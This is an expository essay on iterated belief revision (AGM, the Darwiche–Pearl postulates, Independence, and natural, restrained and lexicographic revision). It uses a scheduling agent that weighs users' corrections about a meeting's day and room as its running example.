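The difficulty is that the decision to accept a sentence depends on much the same things as the revision that follows. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the top of the Tower of Pisa, and they land together. She probably won't conclude from one trial that weight makes no difference, although repeated experiments might persuade her. Whether she accepts the result depends on what she already believes and how firmly.

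The same is true of 30 February. The agent finds the message incredible because of what it would have to give up, so it has to work out at least part of the revision before it can decide whether to revise. AGM has no rule for this decision, even though vetting a message includes weighing old beliefs against new information, which one might have expected a theory of belief revision to explain.

Vetting each message separately can also waste evidence. Suppose three colleagues write independently that the meeting is not on Monday, and the filter rejects each message as too weak to outweigh the invitation. If the agent discards rejected messages, it will treat the third as it treated the first. Boutilier and colleagues argue that an observation the agent does not believe should still affect its state, for instance by making the agent more ready to accept the same observation later.

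A further question is how firmly the agent should hold a sentence that has passed the filter. In the first of two possibilities that Friedman and Halpern describe, the agent treats its observations as knowledge, so it believes each of them and Success holds. It can then never learn that the meeting is not on Monday and later learn that it is, because two contradictory claims about one unchanging situation cannot both be known. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, has the same limitation. According to the encyclopedia, revising by a sentence gives its negation a probability of zero, after which the rule cannot revise by that negation. An agent that treats its observations as knowledge would therefore need a filter that never makes a mistake, and its users could never take back a correction that had passed.

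Alternatively, the agent may weigh an observation against its existing beliefs. It may then observe p without believing p, so Success fails. Friedman and Halpern suspect that many researchers think of observations as known even when their postulates don't fit that assumption.

The choice matters even when a user only confirms something. An abstract example from Friedman and Halpern can be applied to the meeting. Suppose an agent holds its belief about the room more firmly than its belief about the day. If somebody tells it, "Either the day or the room is wrong", it gives up the day. If the user had first confirmed that the meeting is on Monday, the belief set would not have changed, because it already contained m. But if the confirmation counts as knowledge, the agent will give up the room when it hears the same remark.

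They also complain more broadly that researchers propose postulates without describing the situation the postulates are meant for, including what the agent can observe and whether its observations can be false. Human corrections can plainly be false. Success is therefore defensible if it applies only to corrections that have already been vetted, but this leaves the agent's designer with the larger task of deciding how to vet them.

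Fermé calls it unrealistic for an agent always to accept new information, because people tend to reject information that is no better than what they already believe and contradicts it. Several revision operators, including some of Fermé's, drop the success postulate and make the decision whether to accept new information part of the theory.

### Revising by the report

An agent can keep Success and still doubt a correction if it takes as its input "The user said that the meeting is not on Monday" instead of ¬m. Boutilier and colleagues explain the distinction with a robot, which can reasonably be required to believe that a sensor gave a high reading. If the input is instead a claim about the outside world, it may conflict with beliefs so strong that the robot has to conclude that the observation was wrong.

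A report that begins "The user said" is false if an impostor is typing. It is safer to report that "A message from the user's account reads 'It is not on Monday'", which the agent can believe in all five cases in the table. Even the self-contradictory message about Ana causes no problem, because the statement that somebody wrote it is consistent. The success postulate therefore holds for the report, but whether the meeting is on Monday remains open until the agent works out what the report is evidence for.

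Boutilier and colleagues do this with ranks. For each possible world, the agent rates how surprising the message would be in that world and adds the rating to the world's old rank. It then subtracts the lowest total from all the totals, so that the most plausible worlds are back at rank 0. Suppose the scheduling agent gives the message "It is not on Monday" a surprise of 0 in worlds where the meeting is not on Monday and 2 in worlds where it is.

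| World | Old rank | Surprise of the message | Total | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and b (Monday, room booked) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| neither (not Monday, room not booked) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| m without b (Monday, room not booked) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| b without m (not Monday, room booked) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent now believes that the meeting is not on Monday and that the room is not booked, as it would after revising by ¬m. If a false message had a surprise of only 1, "m and b" and "neither" would tie for rank 0. The agent would then have no opinion about the day or the room, as if it had contracted by m. If this user joked so often that the message would be no surprise whether true or false, the ranks would not change. The same rule can therefore lead the agent to believe a correction, suspend judgment or keep its old belief, depending on how firmly it held that belief and how much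 a false message would surprise it.

A report can also be good evidence for something other than its content. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, an agent sends one person several questionnaires that ask about salary. The agent initially thinks the salary is $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. It expects the person to exaggerate, most likely by adding $20,000 every time or by adding $10,000, then $20,000, then $30,000. When the first answer is $60,000, the agent concludes that the salary is $40,000 or $50,000. When the second is $70,000, it settles on $50,000, having learned from both answers without believing either.

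### What the agent has to know about reports

To use reports in this way, the agent needs beliefs about how they relate to the facts. In the general model, it has to rank every combination of a possible state of the world and a possible sequence of messages, which Boutilier and colleagues admit can be onerous. They simplify the task by assuming that the plausibility of a message depends only on the state of the world and not on earlier messages, which they call the Markov assumption. The agent then needs just one rank for each world and one for each message in each world.

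The agent's beliefs therefore depend only on which messages arrived and how often, not on their order. Conversations often break this assumption. "Sorry, ignore that" makes sense only after another message. If two colleagues copied the wrong day from the same email, the second message adds little to the first, but the agent will count it as fresh evidence.

The agent must also believe that a user's message is less surprising in the worlds where it is true than in the worlds where it is false. Otherwise the message won't support its own content. Boutilier and colleagues show that this condition can fail even if, whatever the facts are, a user is more likely to report something true than something false. Suppose that people who earn $100,000 or more usually leave the salary question blank, and that people who earn $90,000 usually give the right figure but sometimes claim $100,000. Both groups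 are more likely to give a true answer than a false one. But an answer of "$100,000" may come more often from people who earn $90,000, and then each such answer is further evidence that the salary is $90,000.

Even this condition does not guarantee that the agent will believe a correction. Boutilier and colleagues prove that when reports meet it, a single report of p convinces an agent that did not already believe ¬p. But an agent being corrected does believe ¬p, and it may need to hear the correction more than once.

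They recover Success for the content of reports by adding a much stronger assumption, that the agent considers false reports impossible. In the meeting example, this means assigning infinite surprise to both Monday rows. An agent that immediately believes every correction is acting as if its users could never be wrong.

Keeping the report helps when a user takes a correction back. Suppose the user follows "It is not on Monday" with "I was joking." An agent that stored only ¬m may have no way to restore m, but one that stored the message can reconsider what the message was evidence for. If it concludes that the user would have made the joke whatever the day was, it can again believe that the meeting is on Monday. It still has to decide whether to believe that the user was joking, since it knows for certain only that it received a second message saying so.

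## Sequences of corrections: the Darwiche–Pearl postulates

A user tells the scheduling agent "It is not on Monday" and a minute later writes "Sorry, it is Monday." The AGM postulates put few constraints on what the agent should believe after the second message. This is because, given the agent's ranking of worlds, they determine its beliefs after the first message but not its new ranking, which it needs to handle the second.

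After "It is not on Monday", the world "neither" is alone at rank 0, and AGM allows any ordering of the other three. If "m and b" now ranks above "m without b", the agent believes after the second message that the room is booked. If it ranks below, the agent believes that the room is not booked, and if the two are tied, the agent has no opinion.

The supplementary postulates constrain a second revision only when the second input is consistent with what the agent believes after the first. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) point out this limit in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* and repeat an example by the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. We meet a woman who sounds smart and looks rich, and we believe that she is both. We would still believe that she is rich if she turned out not to be smart, and vice versa. We then get evidence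 that she is not smart, but later learn that the evidence was wrong and she is smart after all. AGM now permits us to stop believing that she is rich, because after the first piece of evidence we were free to rank "smart and poor" above "smart and rich".

### The four postulates

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, traced such failures to the loss of conditional beliefs. An agent has a conditional belief when it would believe one thing after learning another. For example, we would still believe that the woman is rich after learning that she is not smart. Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates, called C1–C4 or DP1–DP4. In these postulates, Ψ is the agent's epistemic state, which includes its beliefs B(Ψ) and its dispositions to revise them.

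| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words | When the agent revises by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then B((Ψ\*p)\*q) = B(Ψ\*q) | A more specific second input makes the first redundant. | Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then B((Ψ\*p)\*q) = B(Ψ\*q) | A second input that contradicts the first cancels it. | Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves. |
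| C3 | If p ∈ B(Ψ\*q), then p ∈ B((Ψ\*p)\*q) | If q alone would make the agent believe p, it also believes p after hearing p and then q. | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ B(Ψ\*q), then ¬p ∉ B((Ψ\*p)\*q) | If q alone would not make the agent reject p, it does not reject p after hearing p and then q. | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world stays so. |

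Darwiche and Pearl proved that each postulate is equivalent to the condition on orderings in the last column. By C1, an agent that hears "It is not on Monday" and then "It is on Wednesday" should believe what it would have believed after hearing only the second statement. The scheduling agent would conclude from "The room is not booked" that the meeting is not on Monday. By C3, if the user first says that the meeting is not on Monday and then that the room is not booked, the agent must still believe the first statement. C3 and C4 together ensure that an input never makes a world where it is true less plausible relative to a world where it is false.

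None of the four postulates follows from the other three. *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, an online formalization of their results, contains four small rankings, each of which violates one postulate and satisfies the rest. In the one that violates C4, two worlds start out equally plausible. The agent then receives an input that is true in only one of them, and that world becomes less plausible than the other.

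### From belief sets to epistemic states

Darwiche and Pearl first stated their postulates for belief sets, in 1994, and in that form C2 contradicts AGM. Suppose two agents use the same revision operation and believe that a meeting is on Monday, but the first believes the room is booked and the second believes it is not. Both hear "The meeting is not on Monday, and the room is not booked", and now have identical belief sets. Then both hear "The meeting is on Monday." C2 requires the agents to disregard the earlier message, because the new one contradicts it, so they must disagree about the room again. AGM requires them to end up with the same beliefs, because they revised identical belief sets by the same sentence.

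The last message contradicts the one before it, so C2 requires each agent to believe what it would have believed after hearing only the last one. Each already believed that the meeting was on Monday, so the first agent should again believe that the room is booked, and the second that it is not. But both agents have the same belief set when the last message arrives, so an operation that takes only a belief set and an input must give them the same result.

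Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, credit Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann with noticing the inconsistency. Darwiche and Pearl removed it in 1997 by applying revision to epistemic states, so that two agents with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same input. They could not have stored the conditional beliefs in the belief set itself, because a theorem by Gärdenfors and Makinson shows that doing so conflicts with AGM.

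Darwiche and Pearl never defined exactly what an epistemic state is. Most of the literature treats it as a plausibility ordering, but some alternatives keep more of the agent's history. Lehmann used the list of all inputs the agent has received, and Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, proposed a function that takes whole sequences of inputs.

### Taking back a correction

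C2 determines what the agent believes after the user apologizes for a mistaken correction. The message "It is not on Monday" is false in both Monday worlds, so the agent must keep them in their old order, with "m and b" above "m without b". When the user then writes "Sorry, it is Monday", the agent picks "m and b" and believes again that the room is booked, although neither message mentioned the room. This seems right if the user misspoke, since the agent stopped believing the room was booked only because of the mistaken message.

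Restoring the booking is less clearly right if the second message comes from somebody else. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, connect C2 with the Recovery postulate for contraction. They argue that lost beliefs should return when the source that caused the loss retracts its statement, but need not return when a different source contradicts it. On their view, if a colleague writes "It is on Monday", the agent's original reason for giving up the booking still stands. C2 restores the booking in both cases because it does not distinguish between sources.

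C2 also assumes that both messages describe the same unchanging facts. If the user moved the meeting away from Monday and then back, the building's software may have released the room in between, and the agent should update twice instead of revising twice.

Without C2, however, the postulates would do little to protect existing beliefs. AGM permits an agent that forgets everything but the correction, and Jin and Thielscher prove that this agent also satisfies C1, C3 and C4. It violates C2 because it would not recover the room booking after the user's apology.

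### The Independence postulate

Even with C2, an agent can lose beliefs for no good reason. In another example by Darwiche and Pearl, we see a strange animal that seems to be a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red. An expert then examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. We should still believe that it is red, because its color has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. Yet all four postulates permit us to forget the color.

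This happens under natural revision, which takes the most plausible worlds where the input is true, moves them to the front, and leaves the rest in their old order. The table compares it with reinforcement revision, an alternative from Jin and Thielscher.

| World | Before seeing the color | After "red", natural revision | After "red", reinforcement revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
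| Bird, not red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not a bird, red | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not a bird, not red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under natural revision the two "not a bird" worlds stay tied, so when the expert rules out a bird, we have no opinion about the color. C3 and C4 allow the tie because they only prevent the red worlds from losing ground. Jin and Thielscher's Independence postulate requires them to gain some:

If ¬p ∉ B(Ψ\*q), then p ∈ B((Ψ\*p)\*q)

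Independence requires that if q alone would not make the agent reject p, then the agent must believe p after hearing p and then q. In terms of worlds, a p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world must become strictly more plausible than that ¬p-world once the agent hears p, which breaks the tie in favor of red. Independence implies C3 and C4, so Jin and Thielscher recommend using it with only C1 and C2.

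Reinforcement revision satisfies all three. The agent subtracts the rank of the best p-world from the rank of every p-world, and adds a positive number, the strength of the evidence (1 in the table), to the rank of every ¬p-world. If the scheduling agent applies this rule to "It is not on Monday" and then to "Sorry, it is Monday", with a strength of 1 for the second message, it returns to the ranks it started with, however strong the first message was. With a strength of 3 for the second message, it would return to the same beliefs but hold Monday more firmly than it did at the start. The postulates do not address whether a user can restore an agent's earlier state as well as its earlier beliefs. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, complains more generally that postulates specify what revisions must do but neglect what they can do, such as which states of belief they can reach.

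### Corrections with more than one part

Critics have published counterexamples to all four postulates, and C2 has drawn the most. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez published the best-known one in 2000. An agent that knows nothing about an electric circuit learns that its adder and its multiplier are both working. Somebody then says that the adder is not working. This contradicts the first input, so C2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed after hearing only the second input, and so it loses its belief that the multiplier works.

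A user can easily cause the same problem by making two points in one message. Suppose the agent doesn't know who is chairing the meeting, and the user writes, "It is not on Monday, and Ana is chairing." If the user then writes, "Sorry, it is Monday", C2 makes the agent forget that Ana is chairing.

Jin and Thielscher reply that C2 is meant for a single, atomic piece of information. If the agent had learned about the adder and the multiplier one after the other, Independence would have preserved its belief about the multiplier. They also find C2 as natural as C1, because if learning p gives no reason to reorder the worlds where p is true, it should give no reason to reorder the worlds where p is false.

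Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, treat the objection as more serious. They observe that an agent could load a large body of knowledge as one long conjunction and lose all of it on learning that a single item was false. They keep the existing postulates but allow the input to be a set of sentences. Revising by the set {p, q} gives the agent the same beliefs as revising by "p and q", but adds the conditional belief that if one of them proved false, the other would still be true.

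Under both replies, the result depends on how the agent divides up a message, just as the result of revising a belief base depends on whether one note or two record the day and the room. Dividing every message into its smallest parts is not always right either. In an example from Delgrande and Jin, someone hears that Alice and Bob both went to a party, and then that Alice did not. If Alice and Bob are married, it may be reasonable to doubt that Bob went.

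### A careless speaker

Suppose the agent believes that the room is booked only because the user said so an hour ago. The user then contradicts themselves about the day within a minute. The agent might reasonably trust the user less and have no opinion about the room until it can check. C2 forbids this, because it requires the agent to believe exactly what it would have believed after hearing only "It is Monday". The agent already believed that it was Monday, so it must still believe that the room is booked.

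The apology could equally show that the user rereads messages and fixes mistakes, which would be a reason to trust the user more. A ranking of worlds that differ only in the day and the room cannot represent either conclusion. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, acknowledge the objection that an agent with inconsistent evidence should form beliefs about its sources, but they consider only agents that never lose trust in the process that produces their evidence.

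An agent can avoid the problem by revising its beliefs with reports of what the user wrote instead of the contents of those reports. "The user wrote that it is not on Monday" and "The user wrote that it is on Monday" can both be true, so C2 does not apply to them. The agent then has to work out separately how the two reports bear on the booking.

### Stalnaker's coins

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made a general argument of this kind in *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009). He argues that little of substance can be said about repeated revision unless the theory can represent information about the agent's sources. In his main example against C2, each of two closed boxes contains a coin. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert reports that coin 2 shows heads. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then contradict them. Carla reports that coin 1 shows tails, and Dora reports that coin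 2 shows tails. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that coin 1 shows heads.

Elmer said nothing about coin 2, so the agent should seemingly keep believing Dora. But his report contradicts "both coins show tails", the input that combined Carla's and Dora's reports. By C2, the agent must return to what it believed after hearing Alice and Bert, and add Elmer's report. It then believes that coin 2 shows heads, even though Dora, the better witness, said tails. Stalnaker objects that C2 makes us "take back the totality of any information that is overturned", even if the new information casts doubt on only part of it.

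Pacuit and colleagues reply that Stalnaker calls the witnesses independent without specifying in what sense, and that the right answer depends on the sense. They build probabilistic models in which false reports are very unlikely and only the order of magnitude of the results matters, so the models can be translated into the surprise ranks used earlier for messages. In the first model, a false report has a surprise of 1 from Alice or Bert, 2 from Carla or Dora, and 3 from Elmer. In the second, Alice and Bert tend to be right or wrong together, and so do Carla and Dora.

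| Coin 1, coin 2 | Whose reports are false | Total surprise, separate errors | Total surprise, linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Carla, Dora | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, tails | Bert, Carla | 3 | 5 |
| Tails, heads | Alice, Dora, Elmer | 6 | 8 |
| Tails, tails | Alice, Bert, Elmer | 5 | 6 |

If the errors are independent, the least surprising possibility is heads and tails, which is Stalnaker's answer. If they are linked, Elmer's report that Carla was wrong is also evidence against Dora's report, and the least surprising possibility is two heads, the answer that follows from C2. Pacuit and colleagues show that models of this type can satisfy the AGM postulates, so they regard the example as a careless application of the theory rather than a refutation of it.

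This is a good defense of AGM, but hardly one of C2, which gives the same answer however the witnesses' errors are related. The models give the right answer because the modeler has specified in advance how likely each witness is to be wrong, and how likely witnesses are to be wrong together. Pacuit and colleagues concede that such models could disappoint anyone who wants a theory of how beliefs change, because the models include everything the agent might hear from the start.

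Stalnaker anticipated the other possible reply, that Carla's and Dora's reports should count as two inputs. He treats them as one because the agent comes to believe both at the same time, and he notes that the theory does not determine what counts as a single input.

### The conflict with relevance

Parikh's axiom (P), which protects unrelated beliefs, leads to a more general version of the same dispute. In *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki found an initial conflict between the axiom and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Aravanis and colleagues extended the result to languages with any finite number of atomic sentences.

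We can work through their proof for C2 using the calendar example. Suppose an agent obeys (P) and believes that the meeting is on Monday and the room is booked. The user writes, "It is not on Monday, but the room is booked", and then, "Sorry, the room is not booked."

Axiom (P) requires the agent to go on believing that the meeting is not on Monday, because the second message concerns only the room. C2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed after hearing only "The room is not booked". After hearing only that message, an agent that obeys (P) would still have believed that the meeting is on Monday. C2 therefore requires the agent to believe this now, although the user has just denied it and has not withdrawn the denial.

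C2 conflicts with the axiom in this way whenever the agent's beliefs split into separate subjects. Each of the other three postulates, and Independence, conflicts with the axiom for some rankings of the worlds. The result also excludes some attractive operations, including one by Mukesh Dalal that ranks worlds by how many atomic sentences would have to change. The axiom gives the better answer in the calendar case for the same reason as in the circuit example. The user corrected one part of a message, and under C2 the agent discarded both parts.

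### What a ranking of worlds leaves out

The last criticism is of the common assumption that an epistemic state is just a plausibility ordering. This assumption implies that an agent's responses to all possible single inputs determine its responses to every sequence of inputs, which Booth and Chandler argue against in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*.

In their example, someone believes that neither Pam nor Sam will go to a party because it is too far out of town. In one version Pam and Sam have never met, and in the other they dislike each other and avoid the same parties. The person responds to single inputs about who will attend in the same way in both versions. If the person learns that Pam is going, they still expect Sam to stay at home because the party is still too far away, and vice versa. If the person learns only that at least one of the two is going, they cannot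 tell which.

Suppose the person learns that Pam is going, and then that Sam is too. If Pam and Sam are strangers, the second report is no reason to doubt the first, and the person should expect both to go. If they dislike each other, the person may reasonably conclude that Pam has changed her plans. C1–C4 allow both responses.

A defender of orderings can point out that the person also has beliefs about whether Pam and Sam get on, so a ranking of more detailed worlds would differ between the two versions. Booth and Chandler reply that an agent whose language contains only "Pam will attend" and "Sam will attend" could still treat Sam's attendance as evidence against Pam's, or as irrelevant to it, and neither attitude seems irrational. Aravanis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by proving that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates allow more ways of revising than orderings can represent.

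Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, describe a richer structure in which each world has two positions, a better one for when the input is true in it and a worse one for when the input is false. After each input, the agent also moves the best worlds where the input is true to the front, so that it believes the input. When the agent hears that Pam is going, "both go" takes its better position and "only Sam goes" takes its worse one. If "both go" is now ahead of "only Sam goes", the agent will expect both of them once it hears that Sam is going. If "only Sam goes" is still ahead, it will conclude that Pam is staying at home.

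## When a newer statement should override an older one

A user tells the scheduling agent, "It is not on Monday", and a little later adds, "The room is booked", without mentioning the day again. The agent initially thought it was probably either right about both the day and the room or wrong about both, so the booked room gives it some reason to believe the day is Monday after all. Postulates C1–C4 allow the agent to keep the correction or to drop it. Whether it keeps the correction depends on how much weight its revision operator gives to recent statements.

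### Three ways to reorder the worlds

When the agent hears p, every AGM operator moves the most plausible worlds where p is true to rank 0. Operators differ in how they arrange the remaining worlds. Natural revision, which most authors credit to Craig Boutilier, leaves them in their old order. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, puts every world where p is true ahead of every world where p is false, and keeps the old order within each group. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2006) added restrained revision, which keeps the old order except that it puts p-worlds ahead of ¬p-worlds that had the same rank.

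These are the ranks before and after "It is not on Monday":

| World | Before | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and b (Monday, room booked) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| neither (not Monday, room not booked) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m without b (Monday, room not booked) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| b without m (not Monday, room booked) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under all three operators the agent now believes that the meeting is not on Monday and that the room is not booked. The differences appear when the user adds, "The room is booked":

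| World | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| m without b | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| b without m | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Natural and restrained revision return the agent to Monday, while lexicographic revision keeps the correction. Natural revision restores exactly the ranks the agent had before the user wrote anything. Restrained revision restores them too, except that the last two worlds are no longer tied.

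That trace can matter. Suppose the user had followed the correction with "Either it's on Monday or the room is booked, but not both":

| World | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and b | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| m without b | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| b without m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Natural revision now leaves the day undecided. Restrained revision keeps "not Monday" because the correction had already ranked "b without m" above "m without b". Lexicographic revision also keeps "not Monday".

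A simple rule explains these results. After hearing statement p and then statement q, the agent believes either what it would have believed after hearing "p and q" as one statement, or what it would have believed after hearing q alone. Rott (2009), in *Shifting Priorities*, states the rule for natural revision, and Booth and Meyer state it for the other two.

| Operator | The agent ignores p if |
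|---|---|
| Natural | q conflicts with what the agent believed after hearing p |
| Restrained | p and q would each, if heard alone, have led the agent to reject the other |
| Lexicographic | p and q logically contradict each other |

The conditions get harder to meet from top to bottom. "It is not on Monday" and "The room is booked" meet the condition for restrained revision because the correction alone made the agent reject the claim that the room is booked, and the remark about the room alone would have left the agent believing it was on Monday. The "not both" remark alone would have left the day open, so under restrained revision the agent has no reason to drop the correction.

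Lexicographic revision gives recency the most weight. It compares two worlds by the newest statement, then by the one before it, and so on, and uses the agent's original ranking only if the worlds tie on every statement. Restrained revision uses the newest statement, then the older ranking, and uses the previous statement only to break ties. Natural revision is the same but has no tie-break.

### The charge of temporal incoherence

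Rott (2003), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief. Part II*, calls natural revision incoherent in its treatment of recency and finds lexicographic revision more satisfactory. Rott bases the charge of incoherence on the standard that the comparative recency of information "should translate systematically into comparative importance, strength or entrenchment".

The remark about the room shows the problem with natural revision. The agent prefers the newest statement to its original beliefs, but prefers those beliefs to the correction that came in between. If being new counts in a statement's favor, a correction from a minute ago should beat a belief the agent took from last week's email. Otherwise, it is unclear why the newest statement should win. The agent's vetting and acceptance of the newest statement don't explain the difference, because the agent had vetted and accepted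 the correction too.

Restrained revision deals with only part of the problem, although Booth and Meyer present it as showing that the problem can be dealt with. The tie-break gives the correction some influence, but the remark about the room still makes the agent revert to Monday.

Lexicographic revision fully meets the standard, but the standard itself is open to doubt because the order in which statements arrive need not match their importance or strength. For example, someone who answers email from the top of the inbox down replies in roughly the reverse order of the questions, and that order has no bearing on the meeting. An agent could instead let the person making a statement specify its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method by Eduardo Fermé and Hans Rott that takes inputs of the form "accept q at least as firmly as p". A user could then say, "It's not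 on Monday, and I'm as sure of that as I am that Ana is chairing." The correction would keep that strength unless a later message gave the agent reason to change it.

Making every correction as strong as possible would be a mistake. Under an operator that Rott calls radical revision, the agent permanently rules out worlds that conflict with an accepted input, so the user could never take a correction back.

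### Where the operators go wrong

Booth and Meyer tell a story in which lexicographic revision gives too much weight to a recent statement. In a wildlife park, we see a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. Someone who knows the area says that since it is red, it must be a bird. When it comes closer, we see that it is clearly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, we keep the remark because it is newer than our observation of the color, and so we conclude that the creature is not red. Under restrained revision, we give up the remark and still believe the creature is red, which seems right.

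But suppose the creature only seemed red, and the remark came from an expert on birds. Then it is reasonable to conclude that the creature isn't red. The sentences and their order are the same in both versions of the story, so no fixed operator can give the right result in both.

An example from Booth and Chandler can also be used against lexicographic revision. We learn that a woman is a professional archer, and then that she missed the target from five yards. The statements don't contradict each other, since professionals sometimes miss, so lexicographic revision requires us to keep believing that she is a professional. Many people would at least wonder whether she is. If we had heard that she was a professional archer who wasn't wearing her glasses, the miss would have been no reason to doubt that she was a professional.

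Restrained revision has a flaw that matters more for corrections, since it can bring back one that the user has withdrawn. Suppose the user writes "It is not on Monday", then "Sorry, it is Monday", and finally "Either it's on Monday or the room is booked, but not both." The first message broke the tie between a Monday meeting with no room booked and a meeting on another day with the room booked, and the apology does not restore that tie. After the last message, the agent therefore believes that the meeting is not on Monday. Natural revision would leave the day open, and lexicographic revision would keep Monday. Booth and Meyer prove a general version of this result and count it as a way of preserving older information, but it seems wrong to preserve a correction that the user has withdrawn.

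They also report a case, suggested by a referee, in which the order of conversations determines the result of restrained revision. A teacher believes that one of the boys in a class has won a mathematics competition. The teacher interviews the boys in turn, and each says that either he or one of the girls won. If the teacher accepts every answer and uses restrained revision, the teacher ends up believing that the last boy interviewed won. With lexicographic revision, the teacher instead believes that a girl won, which is the only possibility that fits all the answers.

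Booth and Meyer conclude that an agent should switch between revision operators depending on the context, the source and how strongly it holds its beliefs. They leave open how it should choose, and researchers still disagree about how to handle sequences of inputs. Liberatore suggests a useful test of whether a new belief holds only in the situation the agent currently considers most plausible or in every situation. Natural revision suits a hunter who believes that a bird is red because a postman reported a red bird in a thicket. If there turns out to be no bird in the thicket, the hunter has no reason left to expect red. Lexicographic revision suits a zoologist who reads that red birds have moved into the area and can go on expecting red ones, whatever the postman saw.

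Whether a user's correction should survive new information depends on the reason for it. If the room was booked for the meeting after all, the correction "It can't be Monday, we never got the room" should lapse, but "It can't be Monday, Ana is away" should still hold. The agent therefore needs to know the reason as well as the correction.

### The argument for the newer statement

When two statements conflict, an agent can believe at most one of them. It should believe the newer one if three conditions hold. First, the newer statement describes the same state of affairs as the older one, or a later one, so it is not out of date by comparison. Second, its speaker knows at least as much as whoever made the older statement, so it is no less likely to be true. Third, that speaker knew about the older statement, so they have presumably considered it and decided that it was wrong. People often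 treat the latest statement as final, but any of these conditions can fail.

Sometimes two statements only seem to conflict. A user tells the agent, "This week's meeting is not on Monday", and an hour later tells a new colleague in a shared channel, "The team meets on Mondays." General remarks like this allow for exceptions, and the user probably wasn't thinking about this week. If the agent stores the remark as "Every team meeting is on a Monday", it creates a contradiction the user didn't intend, and all three operators then discard the correction about this week. The agent should keep the specific statement, and it can keep both if it stores the general one as a rule with exceptions.

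A newer statement can also describe an earlier time. Suppose the organizer tells the agent on Thursday that the meeting has been moved. On Friday a colleague writes, "When I checked on Tuesday, the meeting was on Monday." The colleague's message is newer and correct, but it gives the agent no reason to doubt the organizer. A message delayed in a queue for a day causes the same problem, which is harder to notice because the message may be written in the present tense.

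The later speaker may know less than the earlier one. If the organizer corrects the agent about a meeting's date, and a guest who has seen only the original invitation then writes that the meeting is on Monday, the guest is repeating evidence that the organizer had already taken into account. The guest's message therefore gives the agent no new evidence.

The hardest case is when the later speaker is as well informed as the earlier one but has not seen the correction. Suppose Ana and Ben organize a meeting together. Ana tells the agent that the meeting is not on Monday, and ten minutes later Ben, who has not read her message, says that it is. Ben's statement is evidence, but it would be equally good evidence if he had sent it before Ana's. Under all three operators, the agent believes Ben. The agent would do better to tell Ben what Ana wrote, because his next answer will then take her message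 into account.

### Time-stamped sentences

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by recording when each sentence is supposed to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Katsuno and Mendelzon in which a belief set contains pairs ⟨p, t⟩, each meaning that p holds at time t. On Wednesday the scheduling agent stores ⟨m, Wednesday⟩, where m now means that the meeting is scheduled for Monday. If the organizer says on Thursday, "I moved it this morning", the agent adds ⟨¬m, Thursday⟩. The two pairs are consistent, so the agent keeps both. When the colleague's message arrives on Friday, the agent adds ⟨m, Tuesday⟩, which is consistent with the other two.

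If the organizer had instead said on Thursday, "You misread the invitation", the input would have included ⟨¬m, Wednesday⟩. That contradicts what the agent stored, so the agent has to revise. The stamps distinguish revision from update, so the agent doesn't need a separate operation for each.

A statement's timestamp has to give the time the statement is about. Software records when a message arrived, but the agent has to work out from tense and context which time the speaker meant, and may get it wrong. If an agent keeps notes between conversations without timestamps, it may not notice when they are out of date.

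Stamps also leave a gap between the last recorded time and the present. To say on Friday what day the meeting is on, the agent must assume that Thursday's arrangement still holds. The obvious rule is that a fact persists until the agent has reason to think it has changed. This again favors the latest information, but "latest" now refers to the time a statement describes. The rule works well for meeting dates and less well for facts like who is in the room. It can't settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because they made conflicting claims about the same time.

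### Merging

When two equally good sources disagree about the same facts, the agent should arguably have no opinion. Lexicographic, natural and restrained revision make this difficult because none of them can make two worlds equally plausible if the agent ranked one above the other. Liberatore notes this for lexicographic revision, and it follows from the definitions of the other two.

Merging gives conflicting statements equal priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it by writing the agent's old beliefs as a single sentence k, so that revision combines k with the new sentence p. If neither has priority, their order makes no difference, so k\*p must equal p\*k. The same idea extends to any number of sources.

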